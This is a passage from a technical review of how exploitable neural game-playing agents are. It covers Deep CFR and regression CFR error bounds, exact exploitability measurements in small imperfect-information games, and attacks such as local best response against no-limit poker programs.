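Here K is the number of play-throughs per iteration, |I| is the number of information sets at which the player acts, |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them, and Δ is the difference between the best and worst results of a hand. The term ε is the amount by which the network's mean squared error on the stored samples exceeds the lowest error any predictor could achieve. If both players' average regrets are small, the exploitability of their average strategies is also small.

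The first term comes from running only a limited number of iterations, and running 100 times as many makes it ten times smaller. The second comes from the network's prediction errors and doesn't contain T, so running more iterations doesn't shrink it unless the network's predictions improve.

The second term appears to contain a mistake. The proof derives a limit on squared prediction errors, then applies it to errors that haven't been squared, so the units don't match. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every regret by 100 but the second term by 1,000. Keeping the square gives 4|I|√(|A|Δ√ε). This still vanishes as the predictions become perfect, but halving it requires ε to be 16 times smaller instead of four times smaller.

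Neither version of the bound gives a useful number. Limit hold'em has about 1.6 × 10^14 information sets per player before equivalent suits are merged, so even in the published version, ε would have to be below 2 × 10^−38 (with winnings in big blinds) for the second term to fall to 1 mbb/g.

The theorem also assumes that the buffer never overflows, although in practice it does. It doesn't cover the heavier weight that the experiments gave to later iterations, or the errors of the final network that reproduces the average strategy. *DREAM* (2020), a successor that needs no simulator of the game, avoids that final network by storing the regret network from every iteration and playing with one chosen at random.

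### Regression CFR

The same two kinds of error appear in an older method, regression CFR, which Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation*. It sweeps through the whole game as CFR does, but uses a single regression tree to predict the regrets at every information set. The tree sorts information sets by a series of tests on features such as hand strength and pot size.

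Suppose the tree's predictions of total regret at each information set are never off by more than ε, and let G be an upper limit on the sum of the squared action values there. Then a player's total regret after T iterations is at most

|I| √(TG + 2T√G ε)

Dividing by T gives an average regret that tends to zero. But total regret can grow with every iteration, so keeping its error below a fixed ε means predicting the average regret more and more accurately. If the predicted average is instead off by up to a constant δ, the limit on average regret becomes

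|I| √(G/T + 2√G δ)

The bound levels off at |I|√(2√G δ), however long the program runs. Waugh and colleagues equate this constant with the error that a lossy abstraction introduces. Grouping hands into buckets is a special case of their method, in which the predictor is a small table that returns the same value for every hand in a bucket.

Experiments in Leduc hold'em followed the same pattern. With size-limited trees, exploitability at first fell as fast as with a full table, then leveled off, at a higher value for smaller trees. With no size limit on the tree, exploitability fell as fast as with the table for all 100,000 iterations.

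The trees also produced less exploitable strategies than buckets did at a similar size. One bucketed abstraction, which separated all three ranks in the first round, gave a strategy sixteen times as exploitable as the one from a slightly smaller tree. Unlike the buckets, the trees showed no sign of becoming more exploitable as their size increased.

D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, extended the theory to other ways of turning predicted regrets into probabilities. For ordinary regret matching, their limit on average regret is

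(1/T) × sum over information sets s of √(4U²T(|A(s)| − 1) + 2U E(s))

U is the largest possible payoff, |A(s)| is the number of actions at s, and E(s) is twice the error in the positive regrets at s, added up over all actions and iterations. With a softmax rule, which makes each probability proportional to an exponential of the predicted regret, the limit is

sum over information sets s of [(τ ln|A(s)| + 2U E′(s))/T + 2U²/τ]

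E′(s) is the accumulated error in the action probabilities, and τ controls how strongly the player favours the action that looks best. If τ grows in proportion to √T, only the average error remains, and it is no longer under a square root.

In tests with linear predictors, regret matching did better than softmax when the predictions were accurate. Softmax did better with moderately inaccurate predictions in Leduc hold'em and one of two versions of Goofspiel. *ESCHER* (2022) estimates regrets from a learned value function. Its basic guarantee assumes a table and exact values, and a more general version adds a term for the value function's error.

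### Why a small average error can hide a large weakness

All of these limits either add up the errors at every information set or multiply a typical error by the number of information sets. This is necessary because training minimises the average error over the situations in the data, while an attacker can choose which situations to steer the game towards.

The rare 10-big-blind mistake from the first section shows how large the gap can be. If the situation comes up once in a million hands of self-play, the mistake costs the agent 0.01 mbb/g. An opponent who can create the situation in half of all hands wins 5 big blinds per hand from it, or 5,000 mbb/g, which is 500,000 times as much before subtracting whatever it costs the opponent to get there.

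The opponent can't choose the cards, so they can steer play into a rare situation only if it is rare because of how the players act. In no-limit hold'em, for example, the situation might follow a bet size that the agent's training opponents almost never chose.

Correcting such a mistake barely lowers the training loss. If one stored sample in a million comes from this situation and the prediction there is wrong by 10 big blinds, the mean squared error rises by 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could contribute about 25. A full buffer of 40 million samples would contain about 40 from this situation.

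Deep CFR has some protection. When it updates the attacker, it tries every action, however unlikely, so it records how well the attack works. If the attacker's network learns this, the attack becomes common in self-play, and the defender soon has plenty of samples to learn from.

Trying every action takes a lot of computation in games with many choices, so DREAM follows only one action at each decision. Such a program has to pick unlikely actions on purpose. El Jaafari (2025), in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, warns that a network that chooses which actions to sample may stop trying some of them. The usual remedy is to choose at random a fraction of the time. With three actions and a random choice 10% of the time, any particular sequence of ten actions is guaranteed a chance of only (0.1/3)^10, or about one in 600 trillion.

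### How CFR+ handles rare situations

Cepheus's program updated every information set 1,579 times, however unlikely players were to reach it. Its regrets for rare situations were small, because CFR weights each value by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead there. But the strategy depends only on the ratios between regrets, so regrets of 0.000003 and 0.000001 produce the same strategy as 3 and 1. A table can store these small regrets separately from the large ones, as long as rounding doesn't erase them.

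A network trained to predict the weighted regrets would do badly, because errors in the small ones would barely affect its training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, note that the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between information sets, and train their networks on unweighted regrets. Deep CFR does the same. A 10-big-blind mistake then counts as 10 big blinds in each sample, but very few of the training samples include it.

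### What the training data must cover

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied how much data a program needs when it can't play the game itself and has to learn from a fixed set of recorded games. Records of both players following an equilibrium are not enough to learn an equilibrium, although records of the best strategy are enough for a single agent in a fixed environment.

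Their proof uses a game in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays the amount shown. The records include many examples of every combination except a₂ with b₁, which pays either 0 or 1.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

If the missing entry is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁. If it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. The records include both pairs but don't show which is the equilibrium. If player 1 chooses a₂ with probability p, they give up 0.25p in the first case and at least 0.25(1 − p) in the second. For any p, at least one of these losses is 0.125 or more, and more records of the same three combinations don't lower that bound.

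Cui and Du prove that the data must cover every way one player might depart from an equilibrium while the other keeps to it, and that no weaker condition is enough in general. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that some games require less coverage, because a program can rule out certain departures without data on all of them.

Self-play isn't limited in this way, because a program can collect the missing data, and the result shows which data it needs. Two strong agents playing each other mostly produce records of good play, but their safety also depends on what happens when one of them does something strange.

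In more recent theory, learning is faster but this requirement remains. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises players for moving away from a reference strategy. The error due to limited data then shrinks as 1/n for n recorded games, compared with 1/√n for earlier methods. A separate optimisation error shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds of self-play. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) also obtains the 1/n rate. Both results assume that the data cover all one-sided departures, and Chen and colleagues also assume that the predictor can represent the values it has to learn.

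The penalty changes the game, so an equilibrium of the penalized game can be exploitable in the original one. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares two methods of this type. Magnetic mirror descent keeps a fixed reference strategy, and its exploitability has a floor above zero. Regularized Nash dynamics periodically replaces the reference with the current strategy and provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

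### Which requirements can more compute meet?

A learned agent's exploitability approaches zero only if the network is large enough to represent a nearly unexploitable strategy, training finds the right parameters, and the training data cover whatever an attacker might do.

More compute helps most directly by allowing a larger predictor. Waugh and colleagues prove that regression CFR converges to an equilibrium if the predictor can eventually represent the true regrets. They point out that a separate feature for every action, with suitable settings, is enough to ensure this. The predictor would first generalise across similar situations, then gradually memorise the exact regrets. In no-limit hold'em, however, those extra features would need as much space as the full table, which is too large to store.

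More training usually improves a network's predictions, but there is no general guarantee that it finds the best parameters. The problem is harder when two networks adjust their parameters directly against each other. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that even finding a point where neither side can gain by a small adjustment is computationally hard in the worst case. The corresponding problem is quite tractable when there is a single objective to minimise. Deep CFR benefits from this difference because each of its networks only has to minimise a prediction error, while regret matching handles the conflict between the players.

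In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove that two neural networks trained against each other very probably reach an equilibrium in a class of games whose payoffs are well behaved as a function of the networks' outputs, though complicated as a function of their parameters. The result applies to wide networks with a single hidden layer each that take turns adjusting their parameters.

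Poker doesn't fit this class directly if a network outputs the probabilities for each decision, because those probabilities multiply over the course of a hand. The theorem shows that a large enough network can make this kind of training reliable, but the required width grows with the cube of the number of training samples. For a buffer of 40 million samples, that cube is 6.4 × 10^22, which makes the required network too large to build.

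Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet by adding compute. Ten times as many hands of self-play contain about ten times as many examples of each situation, which helps greatly with situations that come up once in a million hands but not with those that come up once in 10^20. To cover the rarer situations, a program has to spend its computation searching for attacks.

### The case for optimism

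These theorems give only upper limits on a learned agent's exploitability, so they don't show that it must be exploitable. The limits can be extremely loose, as the one for CFR+ was.

Another reason for optimism is that a good network exists. Every version of no-limit hold'em that people play has a finite number of information sets, and a large enough network can match any finite list of inputs and outputs as closely as desired. The network may not need to be nearly as large as the table, because poker strategies are repetitive.

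The example of the 10-big-blind mistake assumes that the network plays the rare situation badly. A table has to learn each entry separately, but a network that has learned from millions of ordinary hands how much a flush is worth can use that knowledge after a bet it has never seen. The regression trees in Leduc hold'em are evidence that learned generalisation can be much better than fixed buckets of the same size.

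Finally, researchers can use compute to train players against better opponents, such as the best responder that CFR-BR used in limit hold'em. D'Orazio and colleagues cite work in which function approximation sometimes did better than tabular CFR when the players trained against best responses.

In games where computing an exact best response is impractical, another network can learn an approximate one. *Policy-space response oracles*, a family of methods that Xu and colleagues describe, keep a population of strategies and repeatedly add a new one trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Once a new strategy learns to exploit a mistake in a situation that used to come up once in a million hands, that situation comes up constantly, and the agent's training can correct the mistake.

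This last argument matters most for an optimist because it explains how more compute could provide coverage as well as size. Its weak point is the attacker. Xu and colleagues note that learning each approximate best response takes a lot of computation and that the speed of convergence often depends on how many strategies the game allows. The attacker is also a learned agent, so it may miss an attack for the same reasons the defender never learned to stop it.

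The other arguments leave similar gaps. Training may not find a good network even if one exists, and a network can generalise mistakes as easily as good play. The loose bound for CFR+ did no harm because Bowling and colleagues could measure Cepheus's exploitability exactly. A learned agent needs the same kind of measurement, because a loose bound doesn't show whether its strategy is strong or weak.

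## How exploitable are neural agents in games small enough to check exactly?

Neural agents remain clearly exploitable in all but the simplest games where researchers have measured exploitability exactly. In a shortened form of hold'em, Deep CFR loses 18.5 mbb/g to a perfect opponent. In three games with 15 to 27 million information sets, the best recent agents lose between 0.08 and 0.10 units per game, where a win is worth one unit. In two of those games, tables computed with CFR+ lose roughly a hundredth as much.

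### Turning a network into a table

To measure a network's exploitability exactly, researchers run it once at every information set, write the action probabilities into a table, and calculate a best response to that table, as Bowling and colleagues did for Cepheus. A game small enough for this is usually small enough to solve with a table, so exact tests mostly cover games where a network isn't needed.

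Published exploitability figures use different definitions and units, so they need converting before they can be compared. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* adds the two players' exploitability together, while *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) takes the average. The figures below are averages, so those for Deep CFR are half the published ones. Poker papers often use thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), but Xu and colleagues rescale every game so that payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In Kuhn poker, where a player can lose at most two chips, an exploitability of 0.01 on their scale is 0.02 chips.

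### Flop hold'em

Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced *neural fictitious self-play* in 2016. In fictitious play, an older method, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. The neural version trains one network to approximate the best response and another to imitate the average of the player's own past play.

Three years later, *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* compared neural fictitious self-play with Deep CFR in flop hold'em, the cut-down game from the first section, using the same network design for both. Neural fictitious self-play ended with an exploitability of 23.5 mbb/g and Deep CFR with 18.5 (47 and 37 before halving).

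Deep CFR did about as well as a hand-made abstraction with 3.6 million buckets, while storing far fewer numbers. It also needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than a table that merged only equivalent suits. But Deep CFR's exploitability levelled off, whereas that table can eventually represent an exact equilibrium.

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time to find out what determined the final level:

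- With fewer play-throughs per iteration, exploitability fell more slowly but ended in the same place.
- With fewer training steps per iteration, it fell at the same speed but ended higher.
- A larger network ended lower, but only up to a certain size.

These results fit Deep CFR's theorem, which says that running the algorithm longer can't remove the network's prediction errors. Making the network larger presumably stopped helping because something else, such as limited training per iteration, had become the main source of error.

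Some changes that had little to do with the amount of computation mattered just as much. Final exploitability was about 50% higher when the program kept adjusting one network instead of training a new one in each iteration. It was also about 50% higher when the program responded to all-negative predicted regrets by choosing an action at random instead of the one with the highest regret. When the buffer kept only the most recent samples, exploitability began to rise once the buffer was full.

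### Limit hold'em itself

For full limit hold'em, *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* reports only match results. The opponents were solutions of three abstractions of the game, and each result has a margin of error of 2 mbb/g.

| Opponent | Deep CFR's winnings (mbb/g) | Neural fictitious self-play's winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction with 3.3 million buckets | +6 | −40 |
| Abstraction with 33 million buckets | −6 | −49 |
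| Abstraction with 330 million buckets | −11 | −55 |
| The other neural agent | +43 | −43 |

A best responder wins at least as much as any other opponent, so these losses imply an exploitability of at least 11 mbb/g for Deep CFR, subject to the margin of error, and at least 55 mbb/g for neural fictitious self-play. The true figures could be far higher. The 2007 version of Polaris, which used abstractions about the same size as the largest one here, beat professionals by around 52 mbb/g and lost only 26 mbb/g to Cepheus, but its exploitability was 276 mbb/g.

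Nobody seems to have published the exact exploitability of a neural agent in full limit hold'em. Measuring it would be the most direct test of how far the Cepheus result carries over to neural agents, because it would replace the table with a network and leave the game unchanged.

The calculation looks feasible. A network with 98,948 parameters, like Deep CFR's, needs roughly 200,000 arithmetic operations to evaluate one information set. Evaluating all 1.38 × 10^13 information sets would take about 2.7 × 10^18 operations, or eight hours on a graphics processor that performs 10^14 per second. A network that treats equivalent suits differently would need 23 times as many evaluations, or about a week. Real programs would take longer because they run below a processor's top speed, and the best-response calculation would add about 76 processor-days, going by the 2011 method. Even so, the whole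 check would take a tiny fraction of the 900 core-years that Cepheus needed.

### Neural versions of the faster CFR variants

Deep CFR approximates the older, slower form of CFR. In November 2025, Xu and colleagues published neural versions of two faster variants, which discount old regrets and reset negative ones to zero.

Deep CFR's buffer of old samples doesn't suit these variants, because the network predicts an average of the samples, while a reset depends on what the running total was at the time. Xu and colleagues instead train each new network on the previous network's output. In iteration t, the target for action a at information set I is

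max(Rₜ₋₁(I, a), 0) × (t − 1)² / ((t − 1)² + 1) + r̄ₜ(I, a)

Here Rₜ₋₁ is the previous network's prediction and r̄ₜ is the newly sampled advantage of the action over the player's current mixed strategy. The second variant uses a slightly different discount and adds a network that predicts the next advantage.

Xu and colleagues tested both new methods on eight games with between 12 and 81,027 information sets, including Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and small versions of Battleship. Each agent learned from 10 million sampled games and used networks with three layers of 64 units. In most of the games, the new methods converged faster than DREAM and a version of Deep CFR that samples one action at each decision. Xu and colleagues plot each method's final exploitability but don't list the values, and they give no figures for tabular CFR in the same games.

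These games are too small to test the sceptic's main worry. Even in the largest, 10 million training games amount to more than 100 per information set. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such benchmarks reward precise play in a few situations that recur often. In a large game, an agent has to play well in a vast number of situations it never met in training.

Xu and colleagues also trained agents for flop hold'em, where they measured average winnings against five simple rule-based programs instead of exploitability. Their two methods won 116 and 113 mbb/g. DREAM lost 20, with a margin of error of 31, and the single-sample version of Deep CFR lost 78, with a margin of 14.

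The wins are weak evidence of low exploitability, but the losses are more informative because a best responder would win at least as much as the rule-based programs did. A loss of 78 mbb/g is more than four times the exploitability of the original Deep CFR. Xu and colleagues' version is meant for settings without a simulator, where a program can't go back and try every action, as the original does.

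### Policy-gradient methods

Until recently, few researchers could measure exploitability exactly in games much larger than Leduc hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues released software that does so in about 30 to 90 seconds for five larger games. In *phantom tic-tac-toe* and *dark hex*, the players can't see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell must pick again or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn. In hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board, and the other the left and right. In *liar's dice*, the players see only their own dice and take turns making higher and higher claims about all the dice on the table.

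| Game | Information sets | States | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice (two five-sided dice each) | 15.7 million | 236 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.550 |
| Dark hex (3 × 3) | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex (3 × 3) | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.384 |

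A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so an agent that always loses to its best response from both seats has an exploitability of 1.

Rudolph and colleagues asked whether learning methods designed for games are better than general-purpose ones. The general-purpose methods were *policy-gradient* algorithms, which adjust the network after many games to make the more successful actions more likely. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the strategy can change in one update. The other two were magnetic mirror descent and a PPO variant called phasic policy gradient.

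Rudolph and colleagues compared them with neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles, ESCHER (a neural relative of CFR) and regularized Nash dynamics. For each game and method, they ran 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each. The 7,000 runs, each 10 million steps long, took 345,000 CPU-hours, or about 49 per run.

The three general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability overall and did about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and regularized Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

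This result weakens the argument that algorithms descended from Cepheus's will also have low exploitability. The descendant of CFR did badly here, and the best methods came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Convergence theorems were also a poor guide to performance. Fictitious play and CFR provably reach an equilibrium when they use exact tables, but no such general theorem exists for PPO with a neural network.

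Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested one version of each specialised method, that four of the five games are similar, and that other settings might have favoured other methods. Preliminary runs also suggested that exploitability was still falling for every method after 10 million steps, so the final values don't show where any method would level off.

Earlier studies may have underrated policy-gradient methods by setting the bonus for randomising too low. These algorithms usually include such a bonus, and the best average results came with one between 0.05 and 0.2. The default for PPO in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. A small bonus makes sense for a single agent in a fixed environment, where the best strategy need not be random.

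### Less noise in training

In May 2026, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* introduced variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO), a modification of PPO with a less noisy training signal. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 chooses heads and player 2 then secretly chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Player 1's choice is worth 0 on average but earns 1 or −1 in any single game. PPO's usual estimate includes this luck, even if the program knows the exact value of every position.

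VRPO trains a second network to estimate the value of each action, then averages over the possible next actions instead of relying on the one played. This matters more in games with hidden information, because good players never stop randomising.

The experiments used three of the five games above, and each agent trained on about 4.1 million games (2,000 batches of 2,048). The table shows VRPO's exact exploitability next to the best result from four other policy-gradient methods with the same settings. The last column, from Rudolph and colleagues' software, gives the exploitability of a CFR+ table after 512 iterations.

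| Game | VRPO | Best other policy-gradient method | CFR+ table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.0012 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.0005 |
| Liar's dice | 0.092 | 0.111 | – |

(The two teams count the information sets in liar's dice differently, at 15.7 million and 52.4 million. The larger count treats a roll of 2 and 3 as different from a roll of 3 and 2, and includes a further factor of two.)

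In each game, VRPO's exploitability is 17% to 36% lower than that of the best alternative. The margin narrows to 10%–17% if the other methods use their best settings from any of the paper's tests.

The settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. VRPO penalises strategies for moving away from uniformly random play. Cutting this penalty to a fifth of its normal strength roughly tripled VRPO's exploitability, to between 0.23 and 0.33. Doubling the penalty also made the results slightly worse.

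The penalty could also stop exploitability from falling much further. Its coefficient shrinks during training but is still 0.05 at the end. In the two board games, the first move has nine options, and choosing one of them with certainty incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 9, or about 0.11. An opponent who isn't penalised could in principle gain that much on the first move alone, even if the agent had learned the penalised game perfectly. An exploitability of 0.08 therefore needn't mean that the network is too small. Reducing it much further might require a weaker penalty and enough additional training to keep the learning stable.

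Some evidence suggests that longer training helps. In a check of their software, Rudolph and colleagues trained magnetic mirror descent on abrupt dark hex for 10 million steps, and a learned opponent won about 0.20 per game against it. In the VRPO experiments, the same algorithm had an exact exploitability of 0.139. The agents in those experiments trained on more than 20 million moves, since each game takes at least five. But they also had a different network and optimiser, so training length may explain only part of the improvement.

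### Why the tables did better

A CFR+ table ended up about 70 times less exploitable than VRPO in abrupt dark hex and 180 times less in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. (The software's description suggests that the tabular figures may be sums over both players, in which case the gap is twice as large.)

Tabular CFR+ used more computation than the neural runs, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. If one CFR+ iteration takes about as long as an exploitability calculation, 512 iterations take between 4 and 13 hours. On a 24-core machine, that is roughly 100 to 300 core-hours, or two to six times as much as an average neural run in Rudolph and colleagues' experiment.

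Limited coverage of the game is a more likely explanation. CFR+ updated all 27.3 million information sets of abrupt dark hex 512 times each. The VRPO agent played 4.1 million games of at most 18 moves, so it made at most 74 million decisions, or fewer than three per information set on average. Most of these would have been in common situations, so the agent must have relied on generalisation in much of the game. Given that, an exploitability of 0.08 is quite impressive.

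The CFR+ result depended on a fast algorithm as well as a table. After the same 512 iterations, tabular fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.19 in abrupt dark hex and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, which is worse than VRPO, the best network. Ordinary CFR reached 0.030 and 0.016, respectively.

### A game with a known perfect strategy

In ordinary 3 × 3 dark hex, where a player whose move fails can try another cell, the first player can always win without randomising. Rudolph and colleagues found an explicit winning strategy. The game has 6.1 million information sets, but the strategy fits in a single diagram because it only has to cover the situations that can arise when the player follows it.

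The second player always loses to perfect play. An agent's exploitability is therefore the probability that it loses when it moves first against a perfect opponent. Every tabular method in the comparison reduced this probability to less than one in a million within 512 iterations.

Rudolph and colleagues report that agents trained with policy-space response oracles reached an exact equilibrium, which has zero exploitability, in a game with millions of information sets. They did so in some runs but failed in others with identical settings, and the method was one of the weakest in most of the other games. It builds its strategies from best responses that don't randomise, which may have helped in this game because the first player doesn't need to randomise.

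This is an encouraging case for learned agents, but an unusually easy one, since a good poker strategy has to randomise.

### More search during play

An agent can also use extra computation during play. Schmid and colleagues measured the exploitability of Student of Games, which combines networks with search, in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map. Exploitability fell quickly as the networks trained more. It also fell when the program ran more simulations before each move, even with the same network.

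Exploitability is harder to measure for a program that searches than for a network alone, because a search can depend on earlier searches in the same game. Schmid and colleagues fixed a random seed, ran the search at every public state in order, and joined the results into one complete strategy. They repeated this with several seeds and compared the lowest and highest exploitability. If the two are close, either is a good estimate for the whole program.

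These results support the theorem that more training and search bring the program closer to perfect play. However, Leduc hold'em has only 936 information sets even when equivalent suits are counted separately, so a network can train on every situation many times.

### Comparison with Cepheus

To compare games with different payoffs, we can ask how long the imaginary gambler from the first section must play a best response to have a 95% chance of being ahead. Against Cepheus, this takes about 69 million hands, or 79 years at the gambler's usual pace. Against VRPO in abrupt dark hex, it takes at most 430 games, or a little over two hours.

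Deep CFR in flop hold'em falls in between. If results vary as much from hand to hand as in full limit hold'em, the gambler needs about 200,000 hands, or just under three months. The smaller pots in flop hold'em would probably shorten this.

By the same standard, a game with payoffs of 1 and −1 would count as essentially solved at an exploitability of about 0.0002. The exploitability of the CFR+ tables for the two abrupt games was still two to six times that threshold after 512 iterations. VRPO's was about 400 times the threshold.

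The slope of an exploitability curve matters more for predictions than its final value. Cepheus's exploitability was still falling when the run ended, on a graph covering a 10,000-fold range of computing time. Deep CFR's levelled off at 18.5 mbb/g. Better training helped, as did a larger network, up to a point. Policy-gradient agents in the larger test games were apparently still improving when training stopped, so nobody knows whether their curves would flatten at 0.05 or continue towards zero.

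None of these experiments increased network size, training data and training time together over a range comparable to Cepheus's. The abrupt board games would suit such an experiment. Training a VRPO agent took about 45 minutes, and calculating exploitability exactly takes around a minute. An agent could train for 1,000 times as long in about a month, and researchers could plot its exploitability on the same kind of graph as Cepheus's.

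## What can be found out about exploitability in games too large to solve?

When a game is too large for an exact best response, researchers can prove that a program is exploitable but can't measure how exploitable it is. They let an attacker play against the program and count the attacker's winnings, which gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Such attackers have won more than three big blinds per hand from leading no-limit poker programs and have beaten superhuman Go programs in most of their games. Giving the victims more training or search often made attacks less successful or harder to find. In Go, though, new attackers beat all three defences that researchers tested thoroughly.

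### Why an attacker's failure proves little

If an attacker wins 100 mbb/g against a program, averaged over both seats, the program's exploitability is at least 100 mbb/g, since a best response would win at least as much. An upper bound has to cover every possible attacker. The exact calculation for Cepheus did this, but no-limit hold'em is far too large for such a calculation.

The lower bound can be far below the true exploitability. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) considers a no-limit player who always calls, with 200 big blinds at stake. A best response waits for the last public card and then bets everything if its hand is more likely to win than to lose. It bets in half of all hands and wins three quarters of those bets, for an average of 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. An attacker that can only fold or call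 breaks even against the same player.

In Go and chess, even an exact exploitability figure would do little to distinguish imperfect programs. A program that never randomises either secures the value of the game or loses to some particular line of play, so almost any imperfect program is close to maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the training an attacker needs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the least computation needed to train an attacker to win a given share of games without searching more per move than its victim. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on that amount, because a better method might have needed less computation.

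A program can become harder to attack in two ways. The best response to it may win less, or attackers may need more computation to find a strategy that wins as much as before. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation does worse in both cases, so it's impossible to tell from its results alone which change occurred.

### A short look-ahead attacker for poker

Lisý and Bowling's attacker, *local best response*, needs no training, but it has to know how often the program would take each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

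1. It keeps a list of the hands the program might hold, with a probability for each. Whenever the program acts, the attacker multiplies each probability by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescales the list to add up to one.
2. On its own turn, it estimates the average winnings from calling and from each bet size it considers. It assumes that the program may fold immediately, but that otherwise both players check or call until the end of the hand.
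3. It takes the action with the highest estimate, or folds if no estimate is above zero.

Let P be the pot, c the amount needed to call, b the extra bet, f the probability that the program folds, and w the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. The estimate for a bet is

f P + (1 − f) [ w (P + b) − (1 − w)(c + b) ]

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, the program has just checked, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning if nobody bets again. Checking is then worth 4 big blinds. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and the attacker has only a 25% chance of winning against the stronger hands it calls with. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 big blinds, so the attacker bets.

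The assumption about the rest of the hand is crude, but the lower bound is still valid. The attacker plays by the rules and never sees the program's cards, so its winnings can't exceed those of a best response, apart from sampling error.

### What it won from no-limit programs

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which used abstractions. Two were the University of Alberta's entries from 2013 and 2014. The others, Slumbot and Act1, came second and third in 2016, when every match among the top three was decided by less than 24 mbb/g. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/g, with margins of error between 47 and 152.

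| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, from the third round | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the third round | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every program lost at least 3,300 mbb/g to one of these attackers, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The stakes are higher than in limit hold'em, but the comparison with folding accounts for that. As in limit hold'em, programs with close match results had large weaknesses that the matches did not reveal.

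The attacker's winnings depended heavily on its settings. Both versions of Hyperborean lost less to an attacker with 56 bet sizes in every round than to one that could never bet. The attacker bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, often before the program's actions have revealed enough about its hand. Forcing the attacker to wait until the third round to bet raised its winnings from Hyperborean 2013 eightfold.

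Most of Hyperborean's losses came from grouping hands into buckets. An attacker limited to the bet sizes in Hyperborean's own abstraction won almost as much as, or slightly more than, one with 56 sizes.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Players had 100 big blinds each. When opponents kept to those actions, an exact best response won just 90 mbb/g. Local best response, with the same restriction, lost 536 mbb/g, so that match alone would not have revealed the program's weakness.

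With 56 bet sizes from the third round on, the attacker won 2,403 mbb/g. The program treated each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it knew, and often responded badly. A version that chose randomly between nearby sizes still lost 1,981 mbb/g. The strategy came from solving a smaller game almost exactly, and it was at least 26 times as exploitable in the larger game as in the smaller one.

All five programs looked up a stored strategy. Later ones such as DeepStack also solve parts of the game during play.

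### Learned best responses

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a learned attacker that works in many games. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, the attacker faces a single-player problem, so it can use standard reinforcement learning. It also searches ahead, sampling the victim's hidden cards according to their exact probabilities and using a network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

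In small games, Timbers and colleagues could measure how much of the true exploitability the attacker found. Against agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, it found 93% in Leduc hold'em and 97% in a small version of liar's dice. In no-limit hold'em with four actions, it found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69%, while local best response found 99%. Where exact calculation is possible, it is also far faster than learning. A best response in Leduc hold'em takes 30 microseconds to calculate and 150 seconds to learn.

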